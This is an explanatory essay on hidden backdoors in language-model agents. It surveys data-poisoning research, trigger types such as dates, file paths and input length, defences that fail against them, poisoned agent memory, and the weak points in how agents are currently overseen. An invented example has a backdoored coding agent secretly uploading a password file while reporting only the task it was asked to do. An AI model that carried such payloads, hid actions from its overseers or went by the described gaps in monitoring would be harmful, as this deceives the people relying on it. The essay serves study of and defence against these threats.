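# Hidden backdoors in language models that act with little human oversight

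## What a backdoor is, what an agent is, and how the argument runs

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model produces the payload, which is text chosen by the attacker or, if software carries out the model's output, an action. Otherwise the model works much as it did before it was altered. Computer scientists have studied backdoors in neural networks since 2017, at first in systems that classify images. Backdoors have become a more pressing concern as people let language models run commands, move files and use accounts, often without anyone checking each step.

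In an invented example, a small software company downloads a free coding model from a public website, connects it to the company's computers and gives it routine work, such as fixing bugs and tidying old files. The model works well for seven months. Then a developer asks for a list of unfinished to-do notes in a project that happens to contain a folder with a certain name. The model returns a complete and correct list, but while searching for the notes it also runs a command that sends the company's password file to a stranger's server. Somebody planted this behaviour in the model before the company downloaded it.

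### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gives them useful values. A program feeds the model passages from an enormous body of general text, measures how far each prediction was from the fragment that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

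The result continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant or an agent. They train it on examples of requests with good responses, and commonly also let it attempt tasks and adjust the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training usually needs far less computing power than pretraining. An outsider with a copy of the weights can add another round, known as fine-tuning.

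Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, write the aim of fine-tuning as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\, \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y)$$

$x$ is an input, $y$ the wanted output, $f(x;\theta)$ the output of the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a score for the gap between $f(x;\theta)$ and $y$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average gap over the training set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$. The formula has no term for where an example came from, so if enough examples pair an odd folder name with a file upload, the weights will come to fit those examples too. Data poisoning means putting chosen material into training data to change what a model learns, and most of the attacks in this field rely on it.

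A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes a checkpoint for anybody to download, change and republish. Public websites carry many versions that strangers have fine-tuned, and the company in the example downloaded one of these. It had no good way to inspect the model, because a checkpoint is a long list of numbers that a programmer can't read like source code. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a checkpoint is free of backdoors.

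### How a harness turns output into action

A model alone produces only text. It becomes an agent when a harness, the software around it, runs it in a loop and carries out its actions on a computer. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two widely used harnesses for programming. Syros and colleagues describe the loop in symbols:

1. At step $k$ the harness hands the model a context $c_k$. This holds standing instructions, a list of tools and the record of everything so far. A tool is a named function, such as "run a command" or "write a file", with a fixed form for its arguments.
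2. The model, written $f_\theta$, returns an action $a_k = f_\theta(c_k)$. The action is either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. If the action is a tool call in the right form, the harness runs it and gets back a result, $o_k = E(a_k)$, where $E$ is the part of the system that executes calls.
4. The harness appends both to the record, $c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message.

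In this bare loop, nothing checks whether a call serves the user's request. A harness can ask a person to approve a call before running it, but this protects only people who leave the feature on and look at what they approve. The calls also run with the harness's permissions, which are often the same as the user's.

The incident at the company follows these steps. The developer's request enters the context, and the model returns a call that lists the project's files. The listing includes the folder name, so the trigger is in the context although nobody typed it. The model's next action contains a search for to-do notes and an upload of the password file. Both are valid calls, and the harness runs them. The model's closing message mentions only the notes.

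### The two conditions, and two rates that measure them

Syros and colleagues specify a backdoor by three things. The map $\tau$ puts the trigger into an input, the map $\pi$ rewrites the wanted output into the payload, and the poison rate $\rho$ gives the number of poisoned examples as a share of the clean ones. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta^*$ for the altered ones. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

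$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)$$

The altered model behaves like the original on ordinary inputs and produces the payload on inputs with the trigger. In the example, $x$ is a project without the folder, and $\tau(x)$ is the same project with it. The search is $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the search together with the upload. A model that sent out password files every time would meet the second condition but not the first, and the company would probably have stopped using it within a day.

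Nobody can compare two models on every possible input, so in practice $\approx$ means that the backdoored model does about as well as the original on whatever tests its user runs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays somebody else to train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some target. The attacker's model therefore only has to reach that target.

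The attack success rate measures the second condition. It is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)]$$

The false-trigger rate is the share of tests without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway:

$$\text{FTR} = \Pr[f(x;\theta^*) = \pi(y)]$$

Suppose a laboratory ran the company's model on 200 projects with the folder and saw the upload in 180 of them, then ran it on 1,000 projects without the folder and saw the upload once. The attack success rate would be 90% and the false-trigger rate 0.1%. Even this low false-trigger rate matters to an attacker, because at fifty tasks a day the model would make an unintended upload about once every twenty working days, giving the company roughly seven chances to notice in seven months.

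Published figures for these rates are easy to misread. A success rate depends on how many runs the testers allowed per test. A payload that appears in 30% of single runs will appear at least once in five independent runs about 83% of the time. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Under the formula, a run succeeds if the model emits the payload and the harness accepts it, but in their experiments Syros and colleagues counted a success only if the payload ran and had its intended effect. The false-trigger rate measures only one way of failing the first condition. A backdoored model might never misfire and still write worse code than the original, so the researchers measured performance on ordinary coding tasks separately.

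### From misread signs to harmful actions

Gu and colleagues studied backdoors in image models, planted either by a firm hired to train the model or by a stranger who published a ready-made one. Their main test used a detector for American traffic signs, which made one classification per image. It classified a stop sign with a Post-it-sized sticker on it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. On clean images, the three backdoored detectors averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for one without a backdoor. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained a detector on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

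That attacker controlled the whole training process. The one in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) could only add a few pictures to the training data, without seeing the rest of the data or the model. Around 50 poisoned pictures, in a set of about 600,000, were enough to make a face recognition system identify people as somebody else in over 90% of tests with the trigger. In a physical version of the attack, the trigger was a particular pair of reading glasses. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the result to an older kind of backdoor, hidden code in an ordinary program that lets in anyone who types the attacker's secret password, while the program also behaves normally for everybody else.

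Research then moved to language models. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) described pretrained text models whose backdoors appear after an unsuspecting user fine-tunes them. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied the models behind chatbots, which developers train partly on examples from outsiders, and assumed that one of those outsiders was the attacker. As few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model mishandle texts containing a chosen phrase, even in kinds of task that the attacker had not poisoned. When the attacker could also label the examples falsely, models with 3 and 11 billion weights classified hostile texts containing the phrase as favourable nearly 100% of the time, while their accuracy on regular inputs stayed the same. The damage was still a wrong label or a useless answer, which a person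 would have to read and act on.

With agents, that last step disappears. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, considered an attacker who prepares the training data or trains the agent, and they tested agents that shop online and call outside tools. They pointed out that a backdoor can corrupt one of an agent's intermediate steps and leave the final answer correct. For example, an agent may return an accurate translation after sending the text through a service the attacker chose. In the same way, an agent can send out the password file and still produce a flawless list of notes. They also observed that ordinary users can set off such a backdoor without knowing it, whereas earlier work had mostly assumed that attackers would supply the trigger themselves.

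Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, tested backdoors whose payloads were actions: downloading and running a malicious program, clicking a hidden button, or buying a particular product. Their attacker publishes a model's weights and waits for others to use them. Across three open models, three tasks and two methods of fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, averaged over five runs, and the agents never carried out the payload without the trigger. Performance without the trigger mostly held up, though in one combination the share of correct steps on shopping tasks fell from 100% to 86.4%. The models were small, the tasks were short, and half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. An attacker who does the training can poison that much data without great difficulty, but the results are little evidence of how the attack would work on longer tasks. Syros and colleagues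 have since applied the attack to coding agents on long tasks, with success rates of up to 96.2%.

### The argument

The case for treating such backdoors as a safety problem rests on four premises.

1. Models increasingly act under limited oversight: no person approves each consequential action beforehand or reviews it soon enough to undo it.
2. Realistic attackers can plant backdoors in models that other people go on to use.
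3. Testing and further training can leave those backdoors in place.
4. Without a person checking, a triggered action takes effect, recurs and goes unnoticed for longer.

The conclusion is that backdoors in systems under limited oversight are a safety concern that needs its own mitigations.

If any one of the four premises is nearly false, most of the concern disappears. Premises 2 and 3 concern whether a backdoored model gets used at all, and premises 1 and 4 concern how much harm it does if it is. If somebody at the company had read every command before it ran, the upload would probably have failed, even though the backdoor would still have existed. If a routine test could have exposed any backdoor, the company could have let its agent run unwatched with far less worry about backdoors.

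No such attack is known to have happened. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme on backdoors run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The programme tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This doesn't undermine premise 2, which concerns what attackers can do, but it does affect how urgent the problem is and how much anyone should spend on it. The search is only modest evidence that such attacks are absent, because Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

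The last words of the conclusion, "its own mitigations", are harder to defend. A sensible company already restricts its agent, because agents make mistakes and because outsiders can hide malicious instructions in web pages and documents that the agent will process. If those restrictions would also stop a backdoor's payload, backdoors call for nothing new. Some restrictions would stop it, because an agent that cannot open the password file cannot send it anywhere, with or without a backdoor. But a filter that screens incoming text for malicious instructions would not flag a folder name that triggers a backdoor, because the instruction is in the model's weights and therefore in every copy of the checkpoint.

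## What sets a backdoor off, and what only resembles one

In the invented example, the trigger came from the developer's own project. Other backdoors stay inactive until the attacker delivers the trigger, which gives the victim a chance to intercept it.

### Who supplies the trigger

Wang and colleagues divide attacks in which the attacker supplies the trigger into active attacks, where the attacker puts it directly into the model's input, and passive attacks, where the attacker leaves it somewhere in the agent's environment, such as on a web page. "Passive" is slightly misleading, because the attacker still has to put the trigger where the agent will find it. The trigger is often a string of characters so rare that nobody would write it by accident, which keeps the false-trigger rate down but makes the trigger conspicuous to anyone who inspects the input.

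An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger that the victim already has. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, call this an ordinary-string trigger, and they used file paths that contain a certain company's name. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a particular file in a directory. The attacker has to guess something about the victim in advance, but a good guess also targets the attack, because a backdoor that responds to one firm's folder names stays inactive at other firms and for most people who might test the model.

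A date can also be the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a publisher who releases a backdoored agent. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work once the date reached a chosen year. They tested six versions, with one run each, on 1,000 requests with and without the trigger. The attack success rate was between 99.6% and 99.9%, and the false-trigger rate was between 0% and 0.6%. A model has no clock, so the backdoor works only if the harness writes the date into the context.

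The length of a conversation can also trigger a backdoor. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who tampers with the software that a company uses for fine-tuning. The resulting models behaved normally for eight replies and produced a fixed text from the ninth onwards. Across four open models, this text appeared in 98.1% of the later replies on average and in 0.04% of the earlier ones. The text was harmless, so these figures measure how reliably the trigger works but not whether it could set off harmful actions.

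Some triggers, such as a file path, a date or a long conversation, occur in ordinary use, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's systems or even to know who downloaded the model. But the attacker gives up control. A date trigger sets off every copy in the same period, whoever is running it, and a tester who thinks to check for one can set the date forward. Even a secret phrase gives less control than it seems to, because somebody else may discover and use it, as Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

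### Length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so an input can set off the backdoor without containing any suspicious words. A language model receives the position of each token, or fragment of text, because word order affects meaning. From these positions, it can learn to distinguish long inputs from short ones.

Wen and colleagues checked that their backdoor depended on the position numbers. They took inputs well below the trigger length and tripled the spacing between the position numbers without changing the words. The share of inputs that got the attacker's answer rose from 24.2%, about the rate at which that answer would appear anyway, to 100%.

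Their attacker contributes examples to somebody else's fine-tuning data and controls nothing after that. In the basic tests, the models classified texts, for example by sorting news articles into topics, and the payload was one fixed label. The usual training set for news mixed 300 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones, but 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91.43%. However, a model without a backdoor already gave the attacker's label about a quarter of the time, and a wrong label is much easier to teach than a harmful action.

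A separate test came closer to what an agent does. Wen and colleagues trained a model to add a call to an email tool, with the conversation so far as the message, once the conversation had grown long enough. The model produced the call with the right contents in 1 of 100 trials below 500 tokens, 17 of 46 between 500 and 700 tokens, and 24 of 32 (75%) from 700 tokens. With only 32 conversations in the longest group, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 87%. No software carried out the calls, and a leak counted as correct if the first 30 tokens of the message matched the conversation. Wen and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right. Seven hundred tokens is about 500 words, and a coding agent's standing instructions alone can be longer than that, so an attacker who wanted a delay would need a much higher threshold than the ones in these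 tests.

Three existing defences did badly against the classification backdoor:

- ONION deletes words that look out of place. At its most aggressive setting the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small drop came from deletions that left some inputs too short.
- BAIT searches a model for an output that it is suspiciously ready to produce. It found nothing relevant.
- STRIP mixes an input with unrelated text and checks whether the answer stays oddly stable. It exposed the backdoor only when the extra text happened to push the input past the threshold.

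The backdoor is still detectable. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about length triggers can ask equivalent questions at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. In this test, the backdoor made the model reveal its confidential standing instructions, which it had done in every trial a few tokens past the threshold. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, it still revealed the instructions about 40% of the time when triggered. Its accuracy at sorting news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so an owner who checked only the new task would not have noticed the backdoor.

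### Injections, jailbreaks, bugs and unintended goals

If the company found the upload of its password file in a log and didn't yet know the cause, it would have good reason to suspect prompt injection first, meaning hostile instructions hidden in something the agent read while it worked. Matsuoka notes that an injection and a backdoor can leave the same record of tool calls. The difference is in the text that came before the calls. An injection has to convey what the attacker wants, while a trigger such as the folder name only has to be present, and it would have no effect on an unaltered model. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that cleaning the input helps against a backdoor only if the defender already knows the trigger.

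In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its post-training taught it to refuse. This doesn't require any earlier tampering, and the user gets the result they wanted. The developer wanted a list of notes, so the upload wasn't a jailbreak. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, though, because an attacker who is also a user could plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals.

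An agent might also upload the wrong file by mistake. Bugs can depend on strange conditions too, so an odd trigger doesn't prove an attack. The file's destination is also a clue, since an agent is unlikely to send a password file to a stranger's server by mistake. Unlike a backdoor's conditions, a bug's weren't chosen to hide it from tests, so a trial on ordinary work gives a fair idea of how often the agent makes mistakes, but almost no idea of how often a backdoor will appear.

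An unintended goal that a model developed during training is harder to tell from a backdoor. Such a model might behave well when people seem to be watching and differently when they don't. As with a backdoor, the behaviour is in the weights and depends on a condition. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted backdoors partly as a stand-in for this possibility. But no outsider knows the condition for an unintended goal or can exploit it on purpose. There may also be no fixed payload to look for, because the model could pursue the goal by different means in different situations.

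### An unaltered model with a poisoned memory

Many agents have a memory, a store of notes and documents that the harness searches for material to add to the context. An attacker who can write to that store can plant an entry that lies unused until a certain kind of task comes up. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) count this as a backdoor, along with triggers planted in an agent's planning or tools. Their definition lets them test closed commercial models, whose weights an outsider can't change.

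Attacks through memory succeeded in 77.97% of triggered runs with OpenAI's GPT models and 54.82% with Anthropic's Claude models, averaged over question answering, coding and driving tasks. Attacks through planning succeeded in 43.58% and 10.43%, respectively. Feng and colleagues call the GPT figures "trigger persistence" in their abstract but report the same numbers as attack success rates in their results. The averages exclude web tasks, where no attack on the GPT model succeeded more than 9% of the time.

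A reasonable argument for the wider definition is that, to the victim, a poisoned memory looks much like a backdoor in the weights. The agent works well for months and then does something harmful under a particular condition. Matsuoka is willing to call this a contextual backdoor, as long as people always state where it is. But if a backdoor is something trained or edited into a model, a poisoned memory doesn't qualify, because copying the checkpoint to a clean system leaves the memory behind.

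The narrower definition also keeps results from different attacks separate. Feng and colleagues included an attack called BadAgent and measured success rates between 7.49% and 27.47% on large open models, far below the rates Wang and colleagues got by fine-tuning small ones. Feng and colleagues implemented all their attacks as changes to one component of a running agent, so the two sets of figures probably come from different attacks. High success rates for poisoned memory are likewise weak evidence about whether an attacker can get a backdoor into a model's weights.

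### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

It can also be unclear whether anybody planted the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model writes less secure code when its instructions mention topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it published its method.

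CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for, and ran every combination five times. Another language model graded the answers. Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of about 43% that CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

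The Tibet figure is uncertain. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per description, from five runs of 50 tasks, and with so many descriptions some large gaps would appear by chance. The grading model was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person also graded, so its error rate was about the same size as the effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and the pattern is probably more than noise, but it needs independent replication. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which covers an earlier CrowdStrike experiment, and Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) only report the company's findings, so they aren't separate evidence.

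Even if the effect is real, "backdoor" is probably the wrong word for it. The behaviour depends on a condition, as a backdoor's would, and it comes from the weights, since CrowdStrike ran the raw model without outside filters. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It considers it more plausible that political training gave certain words bad associations, which then affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. If that explanation is right, there was no attacker and no chosen payload. The effect's modest size is weak evidence for the same conclusion, though an attacker who wanted deniability might settle for a small effect.

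### What matters to someone running an agent

A company that uses the model to write software for a Tibetan customer has much the same problem whether or not anyone intended it, and should review the code more carefully or use a different model. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame, but it also matters in practice. Somebody who planted one backdoor may have planted others, with triggers chosen to escape tests, which is a reason to distrust everything from the same source. An accidental quirk is more likely to turn up when the company tests the agent on its own kind of work, as CrowdStrike recommends.

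The location of the cause matters immediately, because it determines the repair. Matsuoka recommends a different one for each:

| Where the cause is | Repair |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Replace the checkpoint with a known good one and withdraw models derived from it |
| The agent's memory | Quarantine the memory and rebuild it from records of known origin |
| A tool or extension | Uninstall it, rebuild the software around it and change every password or key it could reach |
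| A web page, email or document | Clear the context and quarantine the material before anyone reopens it |

It can be difficult to tell whether the cause is in the project or in the model. If the company deletes the suspicious project and the uploads stop, it may conclude that the project contained an injection, when it has only removed the trigger. A better test is to give the unchanged recorded context to a different model in an isolated system. If that model doesn't make the upload and nothing in the context asked for it, the most likely cause is the original model's weights. Restarting the agent would not help in that case, because the next project with the same folder name would trigger the backdoor again.

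## What limited oversight means and how common it is

All these repairs start after someone notices the damage. Premise 1 is that agents increasingly work without a person who could prevent a harmful action or undo it in time.

### Degrees of oversight

People supervise agents in roughly five ways:

| Who checks | What happens | Is oversight limited? |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The harness stops before every action and waits for an answer | No, if the person looks at what they approve |
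| A person approves some actions | The harness asks about certain kinds of action and runs the rest | Only if the rest include consequential actions |
| Software approves | A program, often another language model, allows or blocks actions | Yes, unless a person also reviews them in time |
| A person reviews afterwards | The agent acts, and somebody later reads the result or the log | Only if it is then too late to undo the action |
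| Nobody reviews | The agent acts and nobody looks | Yes |

A single harness can offer most of these, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows for Claude Code. By default, Claude Code requires approval to run a command or change a file but not to read one, so even the default belongs in the second row. Users can also give standing approval to particular commands, switch off approval prompts altogether, or turn on auto mode, in which a second language model decides whether riskier actions may run.

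Reviewing an agent's actions afterward works much better for some actions than for others. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code under version control, so they can undo a bad edit they find days later. Nobody can take back a password file that has reached a stranger's server, although the company can limit the harm by changing the passwords quickly. Some users watch the agent live and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This can stop a long mistake halfway, but an upload may finish in under a second.

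### Permissions and capability are separate matters

An agent's permissions determine what it can reach, whether or not anyone is watching it. A hospital might let an agent open every patient's record but have a nurse confirm each request, while a weather service might leave an agent unwatched for months with access to one folder of temperature readings. Real agents differ in much the same way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model scored agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks of a computer system's health averaged 1.1 and 8.0.

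An agent that runs without approval is not always dangerous. Some people run Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, so that they don't have to approve each action. The agent then has fewer permissions as well as less oversight.

More capable models don't automatically get less oversight. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. But in the months before the February 2026 study of autonomy, the median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The stable median shows that most use still came in short stretches, with a person nearby at the end of each. It doesn't show that people delegated the same amount of work,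 because newer models can do more in 45 seconds than older ones could.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic drew the data for that study from interactive Claude Code sessions, which its researchers could follow from start to finish, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. The sample covers thousands of customers but contains single actions rather than whole sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it all themselves.

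People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. This is the most direct evidence for premise 1, but even the experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of sessions.

The increase also comes from comparing people with different amounts of experience, so it is not a trend over time. The analysis included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. On the other hand, counting sessions probably understates how much the agent does without approval. If experienced users give the agent more work per session, the share of *actions* that run without approval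 will be higher than the share of sessions.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and many of the new users brought different work.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns alone. An interruption shows that the user was watching at that moment, but an uninterrupted turn could mean either that the user was satisfied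 or that they were away. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly checking whether the work was going well rather than looking for a hidden upload.

Anthropic also counts the agent's own questions as a form of oversight. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These questions help protect against misunderstandings, but they aren't a reliable defense against a backdoor, because the altered model itself controls when it asks.

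### The figures that count against the premise

The sample of customers' tool calls is more reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. If these numbers are roughly right, agents act entirely alone in a minority of cases, and most of what they do in ordinary work can be undone.

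Anthropic's estimates of human involvement could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, it could mistake a comment that the agent was moderating for a message from someone in charge. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. But its researchers couldn't see what happened after a call left their system, and some customers may have had staff reviewing the results.

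A human can be involved "in some way" without approving the action. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% figure describes what agents did during normal work, so it is good evidence about accidents but poor evidence about backdoors. An attacker chooses the payload and will probably choose something the victim can't undo. The share of agents that could take an irreversible action would therefore be a more useful measure for backdoors, and a coding agent with network access nearly always can. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes about eight irreversible actions a day.

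### Newer data on delegation

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A payload like the company's upload would be one of those commands.

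These percentages measure who came up with a step, so they don't show whether a person then approved it. They do suggest how much of the work an approver would have to evaluate without having thought of it. The kind of work also changed. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying it and running automated processes, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Mistakes in a live system are often harder to reverse than bad edits to a file.

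### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

People who approve an AI's actions without checking them carefully provide little real oversight. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention.

It is tempting to infer that users catch 7% of harmful actions, but this would be a mistake. The catch rate is the chance that a check stops a *harmful* action, and most prompts concern harmless ones. Let $h$ be the share of prompts that concern harmful actions, $c$ the catch rate, and $r$ the share of harmless actions that users reject anyway, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. Then

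$$0.07 = hc + (1-h)r$$

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is for a harmful action. At a 93% acceptance rate, users reject 700 of those 10,000 prompts, and the harmful one may or may not be among them. Users with this acceptance rate could therefore be catching anywhere from 0% to 100% of harmful actions.

The figure isn't strong evidence of fatigue either, because a careful user with a competent agent would also accept most of what it proposed. Fatigue is still plausible because agents propose harmful actions so rarely that a user could approve everything for months without suffering any consequences. Finding out whether users do this would require measuring how often they reject actions known to be harmful.

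Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its employees' agents did more than anyone intended. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, a credential for the service that stores the company's code, to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent deleted branches of shared code after misunderstanding an instruction. These incidents show that agents take consequential actions nobody wanted, even at a company that knows the technology well. They don't show that approval failed, because Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody had approved the actions.

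### Review afterwards, and how much of it people can do

Review after the fact is also limited because agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague traditionally reads before it becomes part of the product.

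By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The company made up the difference mainly with software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
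| A comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on around three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled. A reviewer may read the code carefully and still leave no comment, but one with twice the load and the same working day has less time for each pull request.

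Although people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, they reviewed more in total because the number of pull requests grew so much. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did their follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and incidents.

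This was one unusual company, with a public target and no limit on spending for AI tools. The fall in human review there probably shows what can happen under strong pressure to adopt AI rather than what happens at a typical firm. Code review also covers only the code an agent submits, so it may miss what a backdoor does. The upload at the invented company, for example, would not have appeared in any pull request.

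### Thirty thousand agents at once

The largest deployment with published figures is at Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and that an automated reviewer reads proposed changes first. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. According to figures Anthropic released in September, summarized in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform.

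Software checked every action before it ran. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those went to people.

No group of people could realistically have approved all these decisions in advance. A billion decisions a month is about 22,000 a minute, and at five seconds each, approving them would take about 1,900 people working around the clock. Most were probably trivial, so a person might still have approved the consequential ones, but at this scale that oversight depends on software identifying them reliably.

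These agents received some human attention beyond the 50 escalated transcripts. Anthropic's employees set tasks and use the results, and according to Mint, the company maintains that Claude doesn't operate fully autonomously in any area of research and development that it measured. But a person can supervise a project without ever seeing most of the commands behind it. By the definition used here, much of this work almost certainly happens under limited oversight, with software as the main check.

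### How far the first premise holds

In software development, agents act with little human oversight in a substantial minority of interactive work, and probably in most work at the companies that have gone furthest, but this is not the norm. The evidence for an increase is strongest for the total amount of such work. The number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks in early 2026, so even if the share of sessions on full auto-approve had stayed the same, there would have been about twice as many of them. The evidence that the share is rising everywhere is much weaker, and comes mainly from the comparison between new and experienced users and the fall in human code review at one firm.

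Outside software, the idea that agents act with little human oversight is still closer to a forecast. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Code is easier to entrust to an agent than a medical record or a payment because people can test it and restore old versions, so other professions may not relax their supervision in the same way. A survey published by Anthropic found that 57% of organizations use agents for work with several stages, but it does not measure who checks the agents' actions.

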